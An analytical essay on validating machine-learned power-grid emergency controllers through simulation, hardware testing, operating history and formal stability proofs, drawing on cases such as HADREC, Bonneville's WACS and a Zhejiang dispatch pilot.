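Engineers first check the code by running the simulator on cases with known answers, comparing it with a second program, and confirming that an undisturbed grid stays steady. In *Machine Learning Based Preventive and Corrective Control to Prevent Cascading Failures*, Vittal and Wang (2022) used commercial simulation software to train a controller to adjust generator voltages. They plot two runs without any disturbance, one in which the system oscillates anyway and one in which voltage and power stay flat. This kind of check can expose programming mistakes and bad starting values, but not a wrong model, because correct code solves the wrong equations just as accurately.

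The next step is validation against recorded disturbances. One common method is to feed the voltage and frequency measured at a power station into a model of the station, then compare the model's predicted output with the station's measured output. A mismatch may reveal a wrong parameter or a missing control system. A good match is evidence only about the parts of the model that the disturbance exercised. If a relay did not operate during the disturbance, its setting in the model could still be wrong.

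PacifiCorp supplied HADREC with 30 planning cases and 1,008 snapshots from its control-room system, so PNNL could start its simulations from real operating conditions. But a snapshot does not record how the grid responds to a fault, so the response still came from the simulator. The milestones in PNNL's final report include no comparison with a recorded disturbance.

Recreating a known event falls somewhat short of validating a model. In *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions*, Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues built an electromagnetic transient model of a 2009 event in southern Texas, where a wind farm's controls interacted with a capacitor in a transmission line and caused strong oscillations. They set the capacitor to the lowest value that kept the model stable in normal operation, then provoked the oscillation by raising the wind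 farm's control gains from 2 to 4. Their learned controller suppressed it by choosing a better gain. The model can clearly produce this type of oscillation, but the result is weaker evidence than a prediction that matched measured curves, because the modellers chose the settings that caused the oscillation.

Engineers then vary whatever they are unsure of. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, PNNL and Google researchers acknowledge that earlier learned controllers performed poorly across a wide range of operating conditions, grid parameters and contingencies. They therefore trained one network on many simulated environments, each represented by a short list of numbers. When conditions change, the software keeps the network fixed and searches only for new values for that list. Huang reports that this took 5.3 minutes on a 300-bus test grid. The adapted controller then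 needed 0.7 seconds to find a solution, while a conventional method that optimises its actions afresh for each event needed 63.3 seconds.

Five minutes is short enough for the controller to adapt to changes in load over a day, but too long for it to adapt during a cascade. Adaptation also means that the controller in service may differ from the one engineers tested, so they have to test the adaptation procedure as well. Varying the parameters can expose a controller that works only for one set of values, but not a problem that lies outside the chosen ranges or one caused by a component with no parameter in the model, like the European coupler.

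The last step in simulation is to search for cases where the controller fails. HADREC's Texas controller was trained on 14,000 scenarios, which combined 140 fault locations with 100 patterns of load and generation. Every training fault lasted 0.1 seconds. The test set had 56,000 scenarios, which combined 280 locations with 200 patterns and used faults lasting between 0.08 and 0.4 seconds. Huang reports that the controller scored better than rule-based load shedding in 99.7% of the test scenarios and shed 26% less load on average.

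The result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how often the controller fails. The controller scored no better than the old rules in about 170 scenarios, but a lower score doesn't always mean a severe error, and an unsafe outcome can still get a higher score. Applying the rule of three to the 56,000 scenarios also wouldn't give a limit on the failure rate in the real grid, because the test apparently gave every fault location equal weight (280 times 200 is 56,000), regardless of how often faults occur there.

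A deliberate search could go further by starting from those 170 scenarios and changing the load, the fault or the measurements in whatever direction made the outcome worse. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* covers a related technique, adversarial attack, in which an attacker tampers with the controller's inputs to provoke a wrong action. Such searches can find unusual harmful combinations that random testing would probably miss, but they can't show that none remain. They also won't find a failure that the simulator wrongly shows as a success.

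### What hardware testing adds

In a basic simulation, the controller receives exact measurements from every bus at the same instant, and its commands take effect immediately. Researchers can add artificial noise, as Huang and colleagues did, but they have to guess what real noise looks like. Putting the physical controller in the loop replaces some of these guesses with real wiring and communication delays.

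Hardware tests can expose problems caused by delayed measurements. In HADREC's 300-bus design, the controller could shed up to 20% of the load at a location in each control step. If measurements reached such a controller three steps late, it might order three more cuts after the voltage had already recovered. Hardware tests can also expose firmware faults, such as a device that mishandles a missing value or restarts under heavy traffic. Engineers can deliberately cut a communication link, which is especially useful for testing central controllers. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies these controllers' dependence on long links to remote substations as a weakness.

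The HADREC team did a small part of this in software. They connected the controller to V&R's state estimator, a program that turns raw measurements into a consistent estimate of the grid's state, and tested it on the estimator's output and the original control-room data. These tests could expose incompatible data or sensitivity to estimation errors, but not how physical devices and links fail.

Hardware testing doesn't correct errors in the grid model, because the grid around the controller is still simulated. If the model understates how long motors stay stalled, the real controller will receive the same optimistic voltages as the simulated one did and will pass for the same reason. Hardware testing can even add to the disagreement between the model and the real grid, because engineers often simplify a large grid so that a real-time simulator can finish every time step on schedule.

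Tests with power equipment also remove the need to assume how the controlled device will respond. A real inverter might limit its current sooner than expected or disconnect to avoid damage, and its firmware might differ from the manufacturer's model. Laboratory capacity limits these tests. The generator that HADREC tripped in the PacifiCorp case was roughly forty times too big for the larger amplifier at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. For load shedding, much of the uncertainty is in how motors across a whole city behave, and a laboratory can test only a few of them.

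### How far HADREC went

HADREC ended before either kind of hardware test. PNNL's *Industry Collaboration Powers New Generation of Grid Emergency Control Technology* (2021) says the project aimed to have the technology tested well enough by the end of 2022 to integrate with a real production system. By then the team had released its code, connected the controller to V&R's commercial software and tested the hybrid on a real-world model with 20,000 buses. The final report lists no hardware-in-the-loop test, no closed-loop trial on a live grid and no follow-on funding.

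PNNL presented HADREC as an advisory-mode tool that suggests actions to system operators. Cassiadoro and colleagues, most of them also at PNNL, grouped it with virtual assistants in 2021. They concluded that machine-learning applications could help operators but could not replace existing real-time applications, and listed poor validation under adverse conditions among the obstacles.

Much of PNNL's claimed benefit depends on speed. The final report says HADREC cuts the time for emergency action from minutes to seconds, but requiring an operator to approve each action would lose much of that gain. In the PacifiCorp case, HADREC responded only about 20% faster than automatic protection, which does not wait for an operator. PNNL's strongest argument for speed is therefore an argument for closed-loop authority, although its evidence comes only from simulation.

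Supporters can fairly argue that the missing hardware tests are ordinary engineering, which a research grant need not cover. That is probably true of tests for delays and firmware faults. Validating the grid model is harder because it requires recordings of events severe enough to stall motors and trigger relays, and utilities have few of those.

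## The case that only operating history can justify authority

On the strictest empirical view, the shortage of recorded severe events is a reason to distrust simulation altogether. A real grid contains interactions that nobody has modeled, and neither more simulation nor hardware testing can reveal them. On this view, only operating history could justify closed-loop authority.

Grid engineers have practical reasons to take this view seriously. Taylor, Erickson and Wilson, in *Reducing Blackout Risk by a Wide-Area Control System (WACS)* (2005), write that the safety margins applied to simulation results are usually too small, partly because real operating conditions differ from predicted ones. Their example is a connection between the Pacific Northwest and California rated at 4,800 megawatts, where the margin was a few hundred megawatts. Taylor worked for the Bonneville Power Administration,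 a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission grid. There has also been a clear case in that region of a control going wrong in service.

### The Pacific HVDC link

Two long links join the Pacific Northwest to the Southwest. The first, built in 1967, carries alternating current, and the second, the Pacific DC Intertie of 1970, carries high-voltage direct current (HVDC). *Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026) describes very lightly damped oscillations that appeared on the alternating-current link in the 1970s. Generators at opposite ends of the system swung against each other about once every three seconds, and the swings died away slowly. Power electronics set the flow on the HVDC link, so a controller can vary it quickly to oppose such swings.

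Engineers installed a prototype that did this. Trudnowski dates it to 1978, but he also cites a paper from that year on operating experience with the control, so it was probably running somewhat earlier. They eventually turned it off because it destabilised another oscillation, which Trudnowski calls the BC mode, after British Columbia.

Standard control theory explains how this can happen. A mode is a pattern in which groups of generators swing against each other, and its size changes over time as e^(σt). If σ is negative the swing dies away, and if σ is positive it grows. Suppose the controller varies the HVDC flow in proportion to some measured signal, with gain K. For a small gain, the effect on mode i is

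Δσᵢ ≈ K Re(Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ depends on how clearly the mode appears in the signal and how strongly the HVDC link acts on it. The gain is the same for every mode, but Re(Rᵢ) can be negative for one and positive for another. A controller can therefore damp the swing it was built for while feeding a second one, and engineers who watch only the first will see an improvement.

Trudnowski attributes the trouble to a lack of wide-area measurements. He says that in 1996 engineers still knew little about the British Columbia oscillations and were unaware of another mode, in which Colorado and eastern Wyoming swing against the rest of the system. Networks of phasor measurement units, which use satellite timing to synchronise readings from distant substations, later made these patterns visible. Between 2010 and 2018, engineers designed, installed and tested a new controller that used wide-area measurements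 to damp oscillations through the HVDC link, but it is not operating today. Trudnowski says the project taught engineers a great deal, but he gives no test results, describes no safeguards and does not explain why the controller is out of use. The case therefore shows that the early control failed, but it does not establish that better measurements were enough to fix it.

A similar surprise followed in the 1980s, when power stations replaced slow excitation systems with fast electronic ones. The new equipment was meant to help generators stay in step after a fault, but it also reduced the damping of oscillations. Engineers had to add another device, the power system stabiliser, to restore the damping.

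These cases support the view that service on the grid exposes interactions that designers missed. But they involve oscillations that are present every day, so operators have many chances to notice a control that makes them worse. A controller that fails only after an unusual double outage could run for years without any sign of the problem. Operating history is therefore much less useful for finding the rare failures that make closed-loop authority hard to justify.

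### Proven in use

IEC 61508, a functional safety standard for equipment people rely on to prevent harm, contains a formal version of the argument. A supplier can claim that a component is "proven in use" if it can show from operating experience that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the safety function that will depend on the component.

Having many units in service is not enough alone to meet this test. The component needs a restricted and clearly specified function, and the record must be for one specific configuration of it. Past conditions of use must match the new ones or come close, and the supplier must show by analysis and testing that any difference is harmless. Someone must also have recorded failures reliably, since ten years without a reported fault prove little if nobody would have reported one.

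An operating record is evidence for the configuration that produced it, so after a design change the supplier has to work out what the change affects and produce new evidence for the affected parts. In conventional software, an engineer may be able to show that a new display screen leaves the tripping logic untouched. But retraining a neural network usually alters most of its weights, so it is hard to identify any part of the controller that the old record still covers.

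For a learned controller, such a record would list the version of the network in service, every demand it faced, the actions it ordered, any that operators blocked or reversed, and the outcomes. It would also describe the range of loads and outages that led to those demands.

### Learned controllers in service

Few public reports describe learned controllers on real grids. One of the earliest, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020), describes a software prototype in the control centre of the provincial grid company in Jiangsu, eastern China. The controller was meant to regulate voltages and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines. It exchanged data every five minutes with the company's energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and run the grid. It could calculate an action in under 20 milliseconds.

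The paper calls the prototype "deployed", but it is unclear from the abstract whether any action reached equipment or whether operators approved the actions first. A program can exchange data with an energy management system and still only give advice, or have its outputs logged but never used. The evidence reported in the abstract comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These studies calculated the effects of actions under real operating conditions, but they did not record the effects of actions taken on the grid. The design also included periodic online training, so even a long operating record would have covered a series of different controllers.

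State Grid Zhejiang, another Chinese provincial company, has gone further in a more recent pilot in Xinchang County, where it is testing a dispatch system trained by reinforcement learning. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), solar output surged on 12 June 2026 as temperatures rose, and power began to flow backwards through the local network. The system eliminated the reverse flow by issuing commands to halt hydropower units and changing the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines.

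This sounds like closed-loop authority. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, says the system responded "instantly" and adjusted the lines automatically, but it does not say whether a person approved the commands. It reports 97.2% accuracy for solar forecasts and a rise of about 32% in the local renewable consumption rate from a year earlier, without naming a source for either figure. Both presumably come from the company. Neither figure measures how often the controller makes a mistake. An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad switching decision, and renewable consumption also depends on the weather and on what else the company built that year.

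The report does not include the number of commands the system has issued, how many were overridden by operators, or how many were wrong. It describes one event, in which the controller succeeded. Taken alone, one success in one demand shows only, with 95% confidence, that the controller fails on fewer than 95% of demands.

Still, operating history may be enough to justify authority in a place like Xinchang. Reverse flow from solar panels is frequent there, and a mistake on a few 10-kilovolt lines would affect only part of a county. If the controller had to handle reverse flow on 100 days a year, and those days were different enough to count as separate demands, three years without a failure would put its failure rate below about one in 100. But that record would provide almost no evidence of how the same software would behave in a transmission emergency.

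Some grid operators have not reached this point. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting the charge in batteries and the demand from large flexible loads, and looking for anomalies in market prices. Neither is a controller, and the software the report describes for real-time operations gives operators recommendations.

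### NERC and the final input

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. Its November 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations calls adverse events there intolerable and says the human operator should have "the final input". NERC might therefore seem to take the strict view.

The NERC white paper argues for human approval and doesn't say that a good enough operating history would justify removing the operator. If the operator must always have the final input, even a controller with a perfect thirty-year record stays in advisory mode. Supporters of operating history can cite NERC for its low tolerance of errors on a live grid, but not for the idea that a controller can earn authority through its record.

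NERC has since joined an effort that leaves more room for autonomy. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC as a founding member of SAFERai.power, a project of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). It paraphrases NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, as saying that understanding both the benefits and the risks of AI will be critical. EPRI's *SAFERai* describes a planned framework with four degrees of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. The safeguards become stronger as the software gains more power to act. EPRI aims to release the full toolkit in 2028. Membership does not commit NERC to approving any of the four degrees of autonomy, and Robb's reported remark neither repeats nor withdraws the white paper's position.

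Requiring human approval also carries risks. Taylor and colleagues point out that before the August 2003 blackout in northeastern North America, operators had enough time to disconnect load but were understandably reluctant to do so without fully grasping the situation. In Greece in July 2004, operators ordered manual load shedding, but it was too little and too slow to prevent a voltage collapse. Taylor and colleagues conclude that load shedding should be automatic. They had conventional automation in mind, so their argument weakens the case for always requiring human approval but doesn't show that a learned controller should do the job.

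### The first grant

A controller cannot build a record of acting alone until someone lets it act alone. If operating history were the only acceptable evidence, nobody could justify giving it that authority for the first time.

One way around this is to run the controller on live data with its outputs disconnected, which engineers call monitor mode or shadow mode. Bonneville did this with its Wide-Area stability and voltage Control System (WACS), which could trip hydroelectric generators and switch large capacitors and reactors to stop a disturbance from spreading. WACS was not a learned controller. Its simpler version used a rule, written by engineers, that averaged voltages from seven substations and added up how far and for how long the average stayed below a threshold. When the total reached 2 kilovolt-seconds, WACS would switch capacitors or reactors. At 4 kilovolt-seconds, it would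 trip generators if the average voltage was also below 490 kilovolts.

On 14 June 2004, a fault near the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona lasted almost 39 seconds, and the system lost about 4,600 megawatts of generation. Near the border between Oregon and California, voltages on the 500-kilovolt network fell from 548 to 443 kilovolts. WACS was running in monitor mode at a laboratory five kilometres from the control centre. It reached its decisions more than a second later than its designers expected the finished system to, mainly because the software collecting the measurements could wait up to a second for late data. A link to another utility was down, so the software waited the full second every time.

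Engineers later ran the recorded measurements through the WACS code on an ordinary computer. Without the extra delay, and allowing 170 milliseconds for communications and circuit breakers, WACS would have switched capacitors or reactors about 0.4 seconds before the voltage reached its lowest point and tripped generators about 0.2 seconds before it. With a further second of delay, both actions would have come after the lowest point, too late to help with the first swing. Live operation had exposed a timing problem that could have defeated the purpose of the control, without putting the grid at risk.

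Monitor mode has the same limitation as any replay of recorded disturbances. After WACS's first action, the recording no longer describes the grid that WACS would have faced. In the replay, Bonneville's second version, which also used measurements of reactive power, ordered generator tripping half a second after ordering the switching. The designers had chosen the settings to give the switching time to raise the voltage, which might make tripping unnecessary. But the switching could not change the recorded voltage, so the replay could not show whether tripping would have been necessary. With a learned controller that takes a long sequence of actions, each depending on the last, the recording would diverge even faster from what the grid would have done.

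Advisory mode produces real consequences when operators carry out the controller's recommendations, but the resulting record reflects the performance of the controller and operators together. Suppose they meet 299 demands without a severe error, which supports an upper limit of one severe error in 100 demands for the pair. If operators catch nine harmful recommendations in ten, the controller alone could make a severe error on one demand in ten and still fit that record. A log of rejected recommendations would help, as long as engineers judged each one rather than assuming the operator was right.

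A third possibility is to grant limited authority on other evidence, then use operating history to decide whether to extend it. Bonneville's plans for WACS had this structure. Once Bonneville accepted the demonstration, the installed equipment could serve as a safety net against extreme events. Using WACS to justify sending more power down the intertie would come later and would also need duplicate controllers at two control centres and certification by peer review, because the grid would then depend on WACS in normal operation.

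This is the most defensible version of the operating-history view, but it no longer holds that only operating history can justify authority. Simulation, hardware tests or proof must justify running the controller while the history accumulates, and that period can be dangerous. If a controller makes a severe error on one demand in 100, a trial of 299 demands has a 95% chance of exposing the problem by causing at least one severe failure. That risk is acceptable in a trial of a harmless action, but when the failure is a regional blackout, the trial exposes the bad controller only when the blackout happens.

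### Too few events, and a changing grid

Even after the first grant, severe demands are so infrequent that meeting the 3/n bound can take decades. Taylor and colleagues report one more large event in 2004, the loss of five generating units in New Mexico on 30 November, when WACS correctly did nothing. Their testing also included large-scale simulations, which they call important because severe disturbances are rare. They thought that simulation margins were usually too small, but they still did not rely on operating experience alone.

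Supporters of operating history can reply that engineers do not have to wait for accidents. For more than two decades, Bonneville has deliberately disturbed the western grid by varying the flow on the HVDC link and by briefly connecting a large braking resistor at Chief Joseph, a dam in Washington State. Trudnowski credits such tests with making it possible to monitor the system's modes. They supply real measurements on a schedule, and a utility could use similar tests to see whether a learned controller makes an oscillation worse. But the disturbances have to be small enough that the grid easily survives them, so they reveal little about how it behaves near collapse.

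The grid may also change before the operating record is long enough. Trudnowski reports that oscillation problems in the west have eased since about 2015, as more solar power in southern California altered flows on the alternating-current intertie. A mode can change within a day. When Alberta disconnects from the system, one north-south oscillation disappears, while another slows from about 0.38 to 0.34 hertz and becomes less well damped. A damping control that has worked well for ten years could therefore be operating within hours under conditions that its record barely covers.

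EPRI lists weather, network layout and load patterns among the possible causes of drift in an AI system's performance, and plans to include monitoring and revalidation triggers in its framework. But monitoring can only catch changes in quantities that someone chose to measure. It would not have helped much with the British Columbia oscillation in the 1970s, because the wide-area measurements needed to observe it did not exist then.

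Retraining raises the same problem, except that the controller changes instead of the grid. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights, but the controller then gradually becomes outdated as the grid changes. Some of the operating evidence may still apply after retraining. Suppose engineers replay 300 demands that the old controller handled safely, and the new one orders exactly the same actions at the same times. The new controller would have handled those demands safely too, so the upper limit of about one in 100 on the old controller's failure rate also applies to it. Where the new controller's actions differ, the recording cannot show whether they are safe.

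Testing a new controller on recorded events works only if engineers kept those recordings out of its training. Otherwise the controller may have learned the right responses to those particular events. Recordings of severe events are so scarce that engineers are strongly tempted to use them for both training and testing. Bonneville's engineers retuned WACS somewhat while validating it on the June 2004 event, which was a sensible way to improve the control but made that event weaker evidence that WACS would handle the next one.

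### Pooling records across sites

Pooling records from fifty grids with identical controllers, each facing ten serious disturbances a year, would provide 500 demands a year. At that rate, it would take about seven months to show an average failure rate below one in 100, but it would still take 600 years to show a rate below one in 100,000.

The seven-month figure holds only if the fifty records are independent, and on interconnected grids they are not. The Palo Verde fault in Arizona drove voltages down at the Oregon border. Copies of one controller at utilities across the west would have recorded that one disturbance as dozens of demands, and if it had triggered a flaw they shared, they would all have made the same mistake at once. Pooling is therefore weakest against a shared flaw with a rare trigger. Every site's record stays clean until the trigger occurs, and then the copies may fail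 together, on neighbouring grids that would normally support one another.

A pooled failure rate can also hide one unsuitable site. If 299 clean demands come from fifty grids, each grid contributes about six. On their own, six clean demands support an upper limit no lower than 39% on that grid's failure rate, so a utility that relies on the pooled figure is assuming that its grid resembles the others. For a similar reason, EPRI plans to keep separate evidence on the supplier's product and on each utility's deployment. Local permissions, connections or procedures can make a suitable product unsafe.

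Utilities could train a separate controller for each grid, which would fit local conditions better and might avoid some shared faults. But the fifty controllers would then be different designs, so their demands could not be combined into one record. They would share a training method, for which Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods gives only modest credit. Each controller would also need enough evidence from its own grid before its utility could count it as a success.

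## The case that only formal guarantees can justify authority

Neither testing nor service produces nearly enough demands to bound the probability of a rare failure. Supporters of formal guarantees conclude that engineers should instead prove that the controller handles every demand in a stated set, including combinations nobody would have thought to sample. On the strictest version of this view, a learned controller should not act alone without such a proof.

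Grid researchers usually make a milder claim. *SAVER* (2021), which presents a learned voltage controller, calls the lack of formal safety guarantees a major obstacle to deployment, because breaking operating limits can lead to voltage collapse and cascading failure. Even if a proof removed that obstacle, it might not be enough to justify authority.

One reason to require formal guarantees is that training a controller to respect limits gives uneven results. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes five controllers trained to restore frequency on the East China grid without overloading key lines. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Each faced 20,000 test cases. All five restored the frequency every time, and two also cleared every overload, but the other three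 left overloads in 68, 86 and 16 cases. Even for a controller with no failures in 20,000 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one failure in 6,700, at 95% confidence. Picking the two controllers after seeing the results makes that limit less reliable.

### Designing for proof

The argument for proof came out of aviation. Two years before Butler and Finelli set out the limits of testing, Johnson and Butler, working at NASA, argued in *Design for Validation* (1991) that engineers should design life-critical systems to be mathematically verifiable. They separated random hardware failures, whose frequency engineers can measure, from design errors. They did not try to assign design errors a probability, and instead wanted engineers to rule them out by proving each element of the design correct.

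One of their examples is a computer with five processors that vote on each output. To meet a failure limit of one in a billion, engineers would have to show that fewer than about two hardware faults in a million can defeat the voting. That would take over a million deliberately injected faults, or nearly 1.9 years of continuous testing at one a minute. Engineers could instead design the computer so that no single fault can defeat the voting, and prove it, which would make the test unnecessary.

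This approach restricts what engineers can build. Johnson and Butler would reject a design with exceptional performance if validating it meant measuring hundreds of parameters, and accept a less capable one that needed little measurement. For a learned controller, the equivalent is to choose the form of the neural network before training, so that a proof covers whatever training produces.

### Restricting the network with a Lyapunov function

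A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. We can predict this without tracing the ball's path, because its energy keeps falling until it gets there. A Lyapunov function, written V, extends this idea to other systems. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls over time. If engineers can find such a function for a grid and its controller, they know without simulating any disturbance that the grid will settle.

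Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, applied this to batteries and solar plants that adjust their power when the frequency changes. Their model of the grid at bus i is the swing equation:

Mᵢ ω̇ᵢ = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here ωᵢ is the deviation from nominal frequency, ω̇ᵢ is its rate of change, and Mᵢ is inertia. The net power injected is pᵢ, the damping that generators and loads provide on their own is Dᵢ, and the controller's response is uᵢ. The last term is the power flowing to neighbouring buses.

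For V, Cui and colleagues added the kinetic energy of the generators, measured relative to the final frequency ω\*, to the potential energy stored in the angle differences. They also included a small correction for moments when the frequencies match but the angles have not settled. Without the correction, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = − Σ Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω\*)² − Σ (ωᵢ − ω\*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω\*))

The damping sum can only reduce V. The controllers' sum also reduces V, or leaves it unchanged, if uᵢ never falls when ωᵢ rises, because the two brackets then have the same sign. The theorem therefore requires only that each controller's output increase with the local frequency.

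Cui and colleagues built this property into the network. Each controller has 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. A neuron outputs zero until the frequency deviation passes a threshold, and then its output grows linearly. The controller's response is therefore a chain of straight segments, and the slope of each segment is the sum of the weights switched on so far. Cui and colleagues constrained the weights to keep every sum at zero or above, so training cannot produce a response that slopes the wrong way.

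In simulations on a 39-bus model of the New England grid, an unconstrained network's cost settled at a finite value during training, but the network then sent the grid into very large oscillations. Each training run had covered only two seconds, and no finite set of runs can rule out instability in cases they don't cover. The constrained network stayed stable, and its average cost was about 11% lower than that of the best linear response. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) describes the same contrast for voltage, where a network trained without a limit on its slope caused large oscillations.

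The guarantee depends on the shape of the response and not on particular weights, so it still holds after retraining, which would make an operating record obsolete. It also holds for most values of inertia and most arrangements of lines. These are major advantages on a grid that keeps changing.

The theorem seems to be stated too broadly, though. Cui and colleagues state that it holds from any starting point where connected buses are less than 90 degrees apart in angle, whatever their frequencies. But their argument only shows that V falls while the angles stay within 90 degrees, and two neighbouring generators whose speeds differ enough will swing past that limit before damping can stop them. The argument covers starting points with too little energy to reach the limit, which probably include most ordinary disturbances. Johnson and Butler had warned that a proof can contain an error even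 after a computer has checked it.

For voltage, Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, proved a similar theorem about distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that branch out from a substation to customers. They used a linear approximation:

v = Xq + v_env

The vector v holds the bus voltages, q the reactive power from each inverter, and v_env the part of the voltages that load and solar output determine. The matrix X describes how strongly reactive power at each bus moves the voltage at every other bus. Each inverter changes its reactive power at a rate that depends only on its own voltage. The theorem requires this rate to be zero while the voltage is in band. Outside the band, the rate must act to bring the voltage back, and its size must grow without limit as the voltage moves further out. All voltages then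 return to the band from any starting point.

The Lyapunov function in this proof measures how fast the voltages are changing, weighted by the inverse of X. Engineers need to know only that every line has positive resistance and reactance, not the value of X. In simulations, the constrained controller reduced the control cost of recovering from a disturbance by more than 30% and the recovery time by a third compared with a linear controller, while standard reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage. The published code, *StableRL VoltageCtrl*, models a 56-bus network in Southern California.

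*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) loosens the restrictions on the controllers by letting inverters exchange measurements over whatever communication links exist. The requirement on slope then applies to the controllers collectively instead of to each one, which leaves more room for training to improve performance. The theorems in all of this work cover grids of any size that meet the assumptions. Researchers used the 39-bus and 56-bus grids only to measure performance.

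### Checking a trained network with a solver

Some useful networks have a form that a Lyapunov argument doesn't cover. Engineers can train such a network freely and then use an optimisation solver to search a whole region of inputs for any that produce a bad output. A proof by the solver that there are none is a formal guarantee for that region.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, did this for networks that classify a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe. These are not controllers, but the method carries over. Each neuron receives a number a and outputs z = max(a, 0). A solver for linear problems cannot handle the maximum directly, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis replaced it with four inequalities and a variable r that is either 0 or 1:

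z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ Ur, z ≤ a − L(1 − r)

L and U are lower and upper limits on a. The inequalities force z to be zero when r is 0 and to equal a when r is 1. With every neuron in this form, the solver minimizes the "safe" score minus the "unsafe" score over all inputs in the region. If the minimum is positive, the network classifies every input in the region as safe.

A network with 150 neurons has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of zeros and ones, about 10⁴⁵, so the solver cannot try them all. It lets some of the r variables take fractional values, which gives a quick lower limit on the difference for a large group of combinations. If that limit is positive, the solver discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats.

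On a 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used a network with three layers of 50 neurons. Finding the largest region around an operating point where the classification stayed the same took 5.5 seconds on average on a laptop. After they set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, this took 0.3 seconds, and accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. The searches also found 1,152 misclassified inputs close to training examples. Adding these to the training data raised the smaller network's accuracy to 99.5%.

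The network for a 162-bus grid needed four layers of 100 neurons. The solver found no answer for the full network in 50 minutes, but took 22 seconds for a version with 80% of the weights removed. It proved that this version classifies every state as unsafe when no input has risen from zero generation by more than 65.2% of its range. A direct calculation from the grid model put the true limit at 66.2%. The network therefore wrongly classifies at least one state between these limits as safe, even though the solver's result for the network was exact.

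These networks are small compared with some learned controllers. The policy networks for East China had hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 neurons, so a solver would need up to 3,584 zero-or-one variables to represent a single decision. A sequence of ten decisions would require ten times as many, plus equations for how the grid responds to each action, because an output that is safe in one state may be harmful in another. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) rewrites problems that include grid equations in the standard format of modern verification solvers, so the limits of a 2019 laptop are not permanent. But retraining changes the weights, so engineers have to repeat this kind of check each time.

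### A valid proof about the wrong grid

The voltage theorem of Shi and colleagues assumes that inverters adjust continuously, but real inverters measure, act and wait for the next measurement. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to this case. The proof then also requires that the response not be too steep, with a limit that depends on the time between updates.

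A single inverter at one bus shows why. Let e(t) be the voltage error at step t. The inverter changes its reactive power by −k times the error, where k is the gain, and each unit of reactive power moves the voltage by X. The next error is then

e(t+1) = (1 − kX) e(t)

The error shrinks if the factor 1 − kX lies between −1 and 1, so kX must lie between 0 and 2. Engineers need an estimate of X to choose the gain k. Suppose they set k to 1.8 divided by their estimate. If the estimate is right, the factor is −0.8, so the error changes sign and shrinks by 20% at each step. The proof is valid for every starting voltage.

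Now suppose the true X is 20% higher than the estimate. Then kX is 2.16 and the factor is −1.16. An error of 0.05 per unit grows to about 0.105 after five steps, with each correction overshooting by more than the last. A gain of 1 divided by the estimate would have been safe for any true X below twice the estimate. The table gives the factor for three gains.

| True X ÷ estimated X | Gain 1.8 ÷ estimate | Gain 1 ÷ estimate | Gain 0.5 ÷ estimate |
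|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | −1.16 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −1 | 0 |

With an accurate estimate, the middle gain is also the fastest, since it removes the whole error in one step. It is slower than the high gain only when the true X is less than about 71% of the estimate. Lowering the gain below the middle value increases tolerance but slows correction when the estimate is accurate. The lowest gain is stable for a true X up to four times the estimate, but with an accurate estimate it needs four steps to remove 90% of the error.

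The proof for the high gain was valid. It covered every starting voltage, so even a million simulations with the estimated X would have added nothing. They would all have shown the voltage settling, because they would have used the same wrong value of X. A proof removes the error that comes from sampling a model, but it doesn't correct errors in the model itself.

### Proving how much error the controller can tolerate

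Supporters of formal methods reasonably reply that engineers should prove stability for a range of X, not for one value. Such a proof would have shown that the high gain tolerates an error of only 11% in X, and an engineer who knew the estimate was uncertain by 20% would have rejected that gain.

The reply is stronger than it may look because it replaces a rare event with a quantity engineers can measure. An inverter can change its reactive power by a small, known amount on any ordinary day, and dividing the resulting change in voltage by that amount gives X. If a year of measurements never differs from the estimate by more than 10%, and the proof allows a difference of 100%, the margin is wide. This meets Johnson and Butler's requirement that engineers be able to measure, in a feasible amount of time, every parameter they cannot deduce from the design.

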